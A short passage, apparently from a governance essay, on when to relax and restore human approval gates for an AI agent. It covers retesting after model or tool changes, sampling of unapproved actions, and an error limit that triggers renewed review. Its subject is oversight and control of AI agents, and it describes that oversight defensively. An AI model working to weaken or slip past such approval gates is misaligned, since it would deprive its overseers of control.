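Any decision to relax the gate should lapse when the agent changes. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after a material change to the model, its tools or the kind of case it handles. Between tests, engineers can examine a random sample of the actions that ran without approval. The ICO advises returning to manual review when automated decisions fall outside the agreed tolerance, so the company should set that error limit before it removes the gate. If errors in the sample exceed the limit, the company should restore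 approval for the affected action.
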